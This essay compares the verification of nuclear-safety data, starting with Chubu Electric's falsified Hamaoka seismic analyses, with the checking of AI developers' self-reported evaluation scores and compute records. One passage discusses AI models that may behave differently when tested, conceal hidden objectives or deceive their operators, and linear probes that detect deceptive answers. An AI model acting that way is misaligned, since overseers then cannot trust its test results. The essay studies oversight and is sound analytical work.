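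The simulations contain a random element, so repeated runs for the same fault give different seismic waves. Chubu told the Authority that it generated 20 sets of waves at random and used the one closest to their average. In fact, it had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 sets, and sometimes from nearly 30,000, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, Kamisawa (2026) explains the two methods the company used. From about 2012, staff repeatedly generated batches of 20 waves until a batch gave a representative wave close to what they wanted. After the Authority asked in 2018 for a more severe assumption about a nearby fault, staff began choosing the wave first and finding 19 others that would make it look average.

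Suppose that honest simulations of an earthquake gave an average peak shaking of 1,000 gal (a gal is an acceleration of one centimetre per second squared), and that the company wanted 900. It could take a wave that peaked at 900 and add 19 others from the pool whose average was also about 900. An inspector who checked the 20 waves would find that the program had produced all of them and that the chosen one was closest to their average, but would not see the waves the company had left out. If the company only redrew whole batches, chance would limit how far it could shift the result. Hand-picking the other 19 waves largely removes that limit.

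The Authority broadly accepted Chubu's estimate in 2023. In February 2025, a whistleblower reported the selection to the Authority through a legal channel for reporting nuclear violations, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The Authority began questioning the company that May and kept the matter confidential, partly to protect the whistleblower. Chubu admitted the misconduct to the Authority in December and to the public in January 2026.

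Chubu still held the data during the questioning. In July 2026, the Authority's staff reported that the company had collected and rewritten data after the inquiry began, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. The Authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said, "We suspect there was a cover-up."

In September, a committee of outside lawyers reported false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not judge the remaining 17 because too few documents were left. It concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and continued for roughly 13 years before the Authority heard of it. People had raised concerns with the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them (World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws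 restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026).

Chubu withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned. The committee did not directly link either of them to the manipulation, but it found that top managers had harshly reprimanded the permit team for delays (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2*, 2026). On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the Authority's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. They expected a penalty by the end of the year (Zhang, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026).

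Much of the detail still depends on memory. Based on staff interviews, Chubu's March 2026 report attributed 80 assessments to the method of choosing the wave first. The contractor's reports confirmed only three of them.

### Do operators hide what the grid cannot show?

Shika 1, Fukushima Daiichi 3 and Kori 1 were all supplying no power when the events occurred, which might suggest that operators conceal events that would not appear in grid data.

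However, such accidents also tend to happen during maintenance because, as Kobayashi points out, tests and repairs often require workers to disable safety equipment. The valve work that released the rods at Shika and Fukushima was part of an inspection. Most accidents of this kind would therefore occur in idle reactors even if the grid had no influence on what operators report.

Misconduct at working reactors is a better test. TEPCO's investigation found that staff had hidden scrams at Fukushima Daini 1 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1, both of which happened while operators were already shutting the reactor down for an inspection. A grid operator who expected the unit to stop would have had little reason to ask how it stopped. The falsification of sea-water temperatures at Fukushima Daiichi 1 continued for years, including while the reactor was running, and the output meter provided no check on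 them.

In the concealed cases, no outsider was likely to hold, or to look at, a record that would contradict the operator. That describes the pattern more accurately than saying the reactors were shut down. An idle plant draws electricity, so a meter on the incoming line at Kori 1 could have recorded the interruption. But that record could have exposed the manager only if someone outside the plant thought to check it.

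All these cases became public because the concealment failed, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Hokuriku's disclosure prompted others, and ten incidents of slipping rods eventually came to light at Japanese boiling-water reactors. By the end of March 2007, power companies had reported 97 cases of irregularity or concealment at nuclear plants. Few of these would have been public a year earlier, so a count made then would have been far too low.

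This bias affects some kinds of events more than others. Outsiders would have the best chance of discovering a hidden scram from full power, so the absence of one from these cases is modest evidence that such concealment is rare. The absence of a particular event in an idle reactor is weaker evidence, because outsiders had little chance of finding it. The lengths of the known concealments, including Fukushima's 28 years, are also a poor guide to how long operators can keep a secret, because the list leaves out any concealment that hasn't ended.

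### Anchors for events and for analyses

Discarding 980 simulated earthquakes leaves no physical trace outside a computer, so even a perfect set of off-site sensors around Hamaoka would not have revealed how Chubu chose its seismic waves.

Real earthquakes can sometimes test a forecast of shaking. When one struck Suruga Bay in August 2009, the ground at Hamaoka's Unit 5 shook nearly three times as strongly as at Units 1 to 4, Kamisawa writes, and an investigation then found a soft underground layer that amplified the waves. But only earthquakes that have already happened can provide such a test, and the disputed figures concerned much rarer ones, which may never occur while the plant exists.

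Someone else can repeat a calculation, but nobody can rerun a past event such as the 15 minutes at Shika. In the example above, suppose the peak shaking in individual simulations had a standard deviation of 100 gal. If the regulator ran 20 simulations of its own, their average would have a standard error of 100 ÷ √20, or about 22 gal. The average would almost certainly fall between 930 and 1,070 gal, so the company's 900 would stand out. The regulator would need the company's inputs and a suitable program. It would also have to question the inputs, since rerunning a model with a biased assumption about the fault would reproduce the bias.

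An AI developer's evaluation is more like Hamaoka's simulations than like a scram, because it leaves no trace outside the developer's computers. However, an outsider with access to the same model and test can try to reproduce the score.

Kamisawa, who also writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, argues that the Authority should at least have checked Chubu's supporting data and how the company produced them. The Authority needed either the contractor's full output or simulations of its own, because reading the 20 submitted waves more carefully would not have been enough. On 24 November 2026, Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked the Authority to carry out independent analyses to prevent a repetition, but it declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. Chubu's president said in September that the company would eventually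 reapply to restart the two reactors, which would require the Authority to judge a new set of the company's calculations.

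## AI developers' own test results

If a developer reports that its new model completed 50 per cent of 200 hacking tasks, that figure depends on several decisions the developer made. It could have made most of them differently in good faith and published 40 or 60 per cent instead.

### How a developer produces a score

The developer first has to choose which version of the model to test. It saves many versions during training, and it may test an early one, one without safeguards, or one tuned for conversation. Customers may never get the version it tested. *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that in April 2025, Meta admitted to promoting scores from a version of a model that differed from the one it had released to outside programmers.

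The developer can then write its own tasks or use a public benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large developers, says that a company may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern. Public questions can also end up in training data. If a model had memorised the answers to 20 of 200 tasks and could solve half of the others, it would score 110, or 55 per cent, when its real ability was 50 per cent.

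Tools and prompts can affect scores even more. When OpenAI prompted its o3-mini model to use the programming language Python, the model solved over 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at the first attempt. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the model with its own scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code, read the error messages and try again. With that scaffold, the model solved 11 per cent, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

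A model is more likely to pass a test if the developer allows it more attempts. If it has an even chance of completing a task and the developer accepts any success in three independent tries, the chance of a pass rises from 50 per cent to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts are rarely independent, and an error in interpreting the task will probably recur.

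Somebody must also grade the answers. This is easy when the task is to retrieve a secret code from a computer, but grading a long answer about laboratory technique takes an expert or a second model. Refusals make grading harder. If the model declined 30 of the 200 tasks and completed 100 of the other 170, its score is 50 per cent when refusals count as failures and 59 per cent when they are excluded. The Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects inability or refusal.

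The developer decides which results go into the system card. It will usually prefer a high score for a product feature, but a low score is more convenient for a dangerous capability because a high one may oblige the company to add protections or delay a release.

| Step | Record it normally leaves | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Saved parameters | Developer; customers can use only the released version |
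| Task set | Questions and answers | Developer, or the maker of the benchmark |
| Tools and prompts | Code and settings | Developer |
| Attempts | A transcript of each run | Developer |
| Grading | Marks and the grader's instructions | Developer, sometimes hired experts |
| Publication | System card | Everyone; any list of unpublished runs stays with the developer |

### Why a missing run leaves no gap

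An AI developer's own evaluation takes place only if someone at the company decides to run it, whereas a reactor can scram (shut down in an emergency) against its licensee's wishes. Running the evaluation also changes nothing outside the company.

Completeness is therefore the hardest of the four tests for such a result to pass. Evaluations follow no fixed schedule that would expose a gap. A team may run the same evaluation five times in one day and then not again for a month. If it deletes the worst run, the other four are still genuine and agree with one another. For the same reason, the regulator could not see the seismic waves that Chubu Electric left out of its Hamaoka submissions.

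A cloud company may have a record of the computing time an evaluation used, but no one could work out the score from it. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, which is a useful check on claims about the released product. But many safety results concern a model before release or without its safeguards, and outsiders normally cannot get those versions.

Customers also check developers' claims about what a model can do. If a company exaggerates how well its model writes software, programmers will find out within days. Claims about what a model can't do, such as help make a weapon, get much less of this scrutiny because almost nobody buys a model to test them.

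An internal auditor could compare the published figures with the full log of runs. The Forum recommends some separation between the people who build a model and those who assess it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may have auditors that its policy does not mention, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

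### The best of several runs

Selective reporting can shift a score even if every run is honest. Suppose the model always completes 50 of the 200 hacking tasks, never completes another 50, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. It will complete 100 tasks on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5 tasks, or 2.5 percentage points.

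If the developer runs the test *n* times and reports only the best result, the expected figure is:

expected best score = average score + *c* × standard deviation

The multiplier *c* depends on *n*. For noise that follows a bell curve, it is 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. By symmetry, the lowest run is below the average by the same amount.

| Number of runs | Multiplier | Expected highest score | Expected lowest score |
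|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 56.3% | 43.7% |

A few points can matter near a threshold. If a company's policy calls for stronger protections at 50 per cent and the model's true rate is 52 per cent, the lowest of ten runs will average about 48 per cent. Shorter tests are noisier. With 50 tasks in the same proportions, the standard deviation doubles to 5 points, and the highest of ten runs would average nearly 8 points above the true rate.

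Repetition has diminishing returns, however. Going from ten runs to a hundred raises the expected best score by less than one standard deviation, which is a small gain on a long test, where scores vary little between runs. A developer can gain more by trying different prompts, scaffolds or model versions, because their results vary more. Part of that gain is real, since some variants are better than others. If true ability varies among the variants with standard deviation *t* and the test adds noise with standard deviation *s*, luck accounts for an average of *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²) of the winner's lead.

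If ability and test noise both had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions would, on average, score about 5.4 points above the mean and lose half of that lead in a new test. If the standard deviation of ability were twice that of the noise, only a fifth of the lead would be due to luck.

Developers can easily avoid the bias from reporting only their best run by publishing the average of all runs. Readers can also roughly correct for it if they know how many runs there were and how much the scores varied. If they see only "54 per cent", they can't tell whether it was a typical result or the best of ten.

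### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A 17-point lead means users are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 52 per cent of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64 per cent.

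Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The team found that some providers had privately tested several unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they chose. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google by collecting random contests from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

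Singh and colleagues could count the 27 variants only because Meta tested them on a public website run by someone else. If Meta had compared the same variants on its own computers, the researchers would have had no data to collect.

There is disagreement about how much the practice raised scores. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation unrelated to the real leaderboard. LMArena puts the actual effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The objection is sound, because the gain in such a simulation is proportional to the standard deviation the researchers choose.

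Singh and colleagues also submitted the same Cohere model to the live site twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped.

Both sides are right about this result. The margins were roughly ±21 points, and if they are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation was about 11. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a provider that submits a model twice and keeps the better score can publish that noise as if it were quality. With the same noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. That is far below 100 but twice the estimate from LMArena, which assumed more votes and therefore less noise.

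In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model, and some of that 38-point gap may well reflect a real difference. Each version had only one score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was luck.

LMArena's better defence is that new users keep voting after a model's release, and their votes played no part in selecting it. If a model gained 20 points by luck over its first 2,000 votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce the expected excess to about 10, whereas a figure in a system card gets no such correction. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

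LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. This addresses the complaint about fairness between providers better than the one about selective reporting. The blogger Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first response for avoiding the issue of cherry-picking, and pointed out that the hidden scores would have shown the public how well each company was doing. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. This would make the record complete, but only an operator that runs all the tests itself can enforce such a rule.

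### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that no other model had passed 2 per cent and that o3 reached its score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computation per question. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it and published a score of about 10 per cent on 18 April (date from Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

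Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. On a test of 300 questions, the score of a model with a true rate of 25 per cent would have a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. But the gap has several innocent explanations. The released o3 used less computing power than the version OpenAI had tested in December. *Behind the Numbers* adds that Epoch had used an updated set of questions, and that Epoch thought OpenAI might have had a more powerful scaffold. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, although the higher one became the headline.

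Another possible explanation for the difference between the two scores, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, drew attention because OpenAI owned the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and had the problems and solutions for all but 50. Access does not mean that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and nothing in the two scores suggests that it did. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the 50 reserved questions, but only a large difference would be noticeable, because with a true rate of 25 per cent the standard deviation on 50 questions is about 6 percentage points.

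Epoch's test showed that the released model scores about 10 per cent under Epoch's conditions. It could not show how much each explanation contributed to the rest of the gap, because OpenAI held the December transcripts, scaffold and model version.

Some newer indicators would make even this comparison difficult. Epoch publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, using internal benchmarks as well as public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model does not need a result on every benchmark.

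That flexibility is useful for comparing models released years apart, but readers cannot tell from the final score whether a benchmark is missing. The method can adjust for a benchmark's difficulty, but if a developer left out the benchmarks on which its model had done unexpectedly badly, the index would be too high. Outsiders without access to the internal tests cannot recalculate the score. There is no evidence that Anthropic has selected benchmarks in this way.

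### Claims that a model lacks something

A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can hack, but showing that a model has no hidden objective, or that it would not deceive its operators, is much harder. Models may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. If a model conceals a tendency whenever it is tested, its results will look the same as those of a model without the tendency. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on this point.

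If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful behaviour is below about one in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the tests. Running 30,000 tests with the same result would lower that limit to about one in 10,000, but it still wouldn't apply to other conditions.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the kind of evidence offered cannot support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular skill, but they object to using them to claim that a model lacks a hidden property.

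To find out how often governments rely on such claims, they coded 21 laws, policies and other instruments, 17 of them national or international measures that followed a 2019 baseline. For each instrument, they compared the access to a model that the evidence it accepts would require with the access that outside testers routinely get. The levels of access range from using the model as a customer would, through reading the developer's documents and seeing some of the model's internal workings, to full access and then state supervision. A green rating means that outsiders can already verify the claims, amber that they could with better-arranged access, and red that they would need access nobody currently provides at scale.

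Sixteen instruments were rated amber and three red. The red ones were the European Union AI Act's provisions on human oversight and conformity checks, California's SB-53, and SB-1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's testing framework was rated part green and part amber because tests can support most of its claims. A United Nations resolution received no colour.

The coding deserves less confidence than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text and took the others from summaries and secondary sources. They acknowledge that the colours depend partly on a judgement about what access outsiders should have. Their discussion refers to four red rows, but their table contains three. They also write that SB-53, one of the four rows they checked, dropped the earlier bill's civil penalties, but Stelling and colleagues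 cite the section that sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A deeper problem is that the colour coding assumes much of what it is supposed to demonstrate. They define a row as red when its evidence requires more access than outsiders have. Yet they list the same evidence, behavioural tests and documents, for both SB-53, which is red, and South Korea's AI law, which is amber. They coded SB-53 red because they think such evidence cannot support the law's claims about catastrophic risk. Their sensitivity test does not address this problem, because it recolours the five most debatable amber rows but keeps that assumption.

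The logical point does not depend on the table. A regulator would still not know whether a model has a hidden objective even if the developer's report of finding no sign of one were accurate and complete.

Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model to supplement behavioural tests. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But the developer also holds the data on internal activity, so a probe result it reports is no more independent than a test score it reports. In their proposed pilot, an outsider would repeat the measurement on sealed hardware, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the developer's result failed to replicate. The duty to publish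 could be the most valuable part, and it would work equally well for ordinary evaluations.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an indicator that avoids several of the steps at which a score can move. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

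loss = average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean that a model predicts text better. If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI published its own figures for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. These must be loss values or something similar, because perplexity cannot be less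 than 1.

Measuring loss requires no tools, repeated attempts or grader, but a developer still chooses the text and how to divide it into tokens. If two systems each have a total loss of 500 on the same passage, their predictions are equally good, but a system that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a loss per token of 2.0, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss per token of 2.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text that the models had not seen in training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

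Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists them. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Developers can change the number by how they set up training or format the test. A limit could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

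The figures support the first objection well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but also a lower index score. However, these comparisons rely on the index, which is another indicator that a developer calculates for itself.

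In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the same objection from outside, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. Among reasoning models whose base versions had equal perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

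Outsiders cannot repeat the loss measurement on most closed models, because developers release a model only after reinforcement learning and keep the base version, whose loss the proposal would limit. According to oaoage, the two companies that published loss curves each measure loss with their own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

A binding limit would also change developers' incentives. In November, OpenAI could use a low loss to advertise its progress. A company close to the limit would prefer a higher loss, which it could get without weakening its model by choosing less predictable test text. Fixed text and shared code would prevent this, but someone would still have to confirm that the company had tested its most capable base model and not an older one.

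Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims, as Stanciuc reports. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, repeated the call on 30 November for agreed limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Rivals would have the expertise and a strong motive to catch a competitor that understated its progress, but they might be less eager to object to a definition that was lenient to all of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further indicators, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic measured the first figures itself, and says it will embed independent evaluators from outside the industry, with access to internal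 data, to monitor the figures.

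## Chip, electricity and data-centre records

A developer can run an evaluation overnight on a few machines, but training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The chips need a large power supply and turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the building also needs rows of cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas for OpenAI, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 football pitches. It will have over 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4.

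Training is the part of AI development that most resembles a running reactor, because several outside organisations hold records of it. Those records concern compute, the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as a good basis for outside checks because it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it.

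### Who holds which record

Chip makers know how many AI chips they have sold and who bought them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced chips, so a regulator could record new chips at the factory. But Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of the millions of chips already in use. A maker's sales records identify the first buyer, who may since have resold or moved the chips.

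Cloud providers bill for the chips they rent out, so they know how many each customer used and for how long. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and has also made deals with SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article on the prospectus for its share sale. Compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, that would pay for about a million chips running non-stop for the quarter.

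No single provider can see all of Anthropic's work, because Anthropic's own software distributes jobs among different providers' chips. The providers are also less independent than a grid operator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, buy from it and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its compute needs.

The electricity company meters what a site consumes. Its figures are the closest equivalent to a nuclear plant's output meter, but they leave out any power the site generates itself. Local governments hold building and environmental permits, many of which are public. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each.

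Anyone can buy satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers recognise an AI data centre in them by its outdoor cooling units, rows of generators and electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land and put up the walls, but counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better. Epoch AI publishes its method, while the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

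### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose the evidence points to a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the servers and network, the site holds 100,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 71,000 chips. The compute they can devote to training is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site with about 70,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. California's SB-53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold this site could pass in about 41 days.

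Each of these assumptions is debatable. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 237 MW of computing equipment and the computing power of 199,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. The 100 MW might also include cooling, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the power of a whole facility at around 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip represents numbers. An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use.

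| Change to the example | Training compute over the period |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.2 kW per chip instead of 1.4 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| The 100 MW includes cooling | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, at the same utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days instead of 90 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the chips serve users | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All the chips serve users | 0 |

Most of these changes alter the answer by a factor of two or less, except for changes in what the chips are doing. A company can switch its chips from training a model to answering customers' questions, and its electricity bill may barely change.

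Patterns of power use might help to tell the two apart, but Scher and Thiergart think a well-funded cheat could disguise them, for example by making training 20 per cent slower, which would stretch the 90 days in the example to about 112. They have more confidence in the method if an inspector first reads the code of an approved job while measuring its power draw, then checks that later readings match.

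### What outsiders have measured

To estimate a data centre's power use, Epoch AI often starts with the cooling equipment, because a building that uses 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat. At one building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. At Stargate Abilene, six estimates based on different evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

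Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of the electrical power supplied for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure should therefore usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Judging by product specifications, cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what Epoch's model predicts. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But Epoch had used those same figures to adjust the model, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

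The catalogue also covered only an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even at a well-studied site, the researchers may not know who uses the chips. They list Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but mark this as speculative.

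The institute also estimates the compute used to train individual models. If a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, this can be done without examining data centres, because training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of leading closed models seldom publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware and guess how long the training run lasted.

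Those guesses widen the error. In the 100 MW example, suppose the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, utilisation could be from 30 to 50 per cent, and the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days. If all the errors went the same way, the true figure could be as low as 0.8 × 10²⁶ or as high as 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The legal threshold falls inside that range, so a regulator could use the estimate as a reason to question the developer but would need better evidence to impose a fine.

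### What scale can tell a regulator

Most of these records do well on origin and custody. Permits are weaker on origin because the applicant writes the figures. All of the records have problems with completeness.

| Record | Origin | Custody | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The sale creates it | Chip maker | Number of chips a company could use | Loses track of resold chips |
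| Cloud use and billing | The rental creates it | Provider, which may also be an investor | Amount and dates of chip use | Each provider sees only its own part |
| Electricity meter | Consumption creates it | Utility | How busy a site is | Misses on-site generation |
| Permits | The applicant writes it | Local government | Planned capacity | Online records vary by place |
| Satellite images | The building itself is visible | Satellite company | Size of the site and dates of construction | Hidden and small sites are easy to miss |

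Chip, electricity and data-centre records are evidence of the scale of training and, to some extent, its timing. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One removes instructions for making weapons from the training text and spends months strengthening its safeguards, while the other does neither. They could have identical chip purchases and electricity bills even if one model had a jailbreak rate of 2 per cent and the other 60 per cent. Nothing outside the data centres would help a regulator check either rate.

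Regulators can still use scale to decide where to look. Scher and Thiergart regard the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger at present, but one that is unlikely to remain sufficient. If a company controls a 100 MW site and has declared no model above 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator can ask what the chips did for the past year. Physical records can therefore help expose undeclared models, which have no system cards to check. The regulator would then have to get evidence about the models' safety by other means.

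### Checks that are ready and checks that are not

Scher and Thiergart considered how countries such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Even so, they thought several basic checks could be working within a year if governments granted access.

| Check | Readiness, as of November 2024 | What it would show |
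|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Who has declared which chips |
| Inspectors counting chips | Under 1 year | Whether the declared chips are present |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | New construction, though not reliably whether it is for AI |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Under 2 years | Whether chips enter or leave |
| Locating chips by the delay in their replies to servers | 2–4 years | Roughly where each chip is |
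| Seals and other signs of tampering | 1–5 years | Whether someone has interfered with a chip |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Whether the chips did what the log says |
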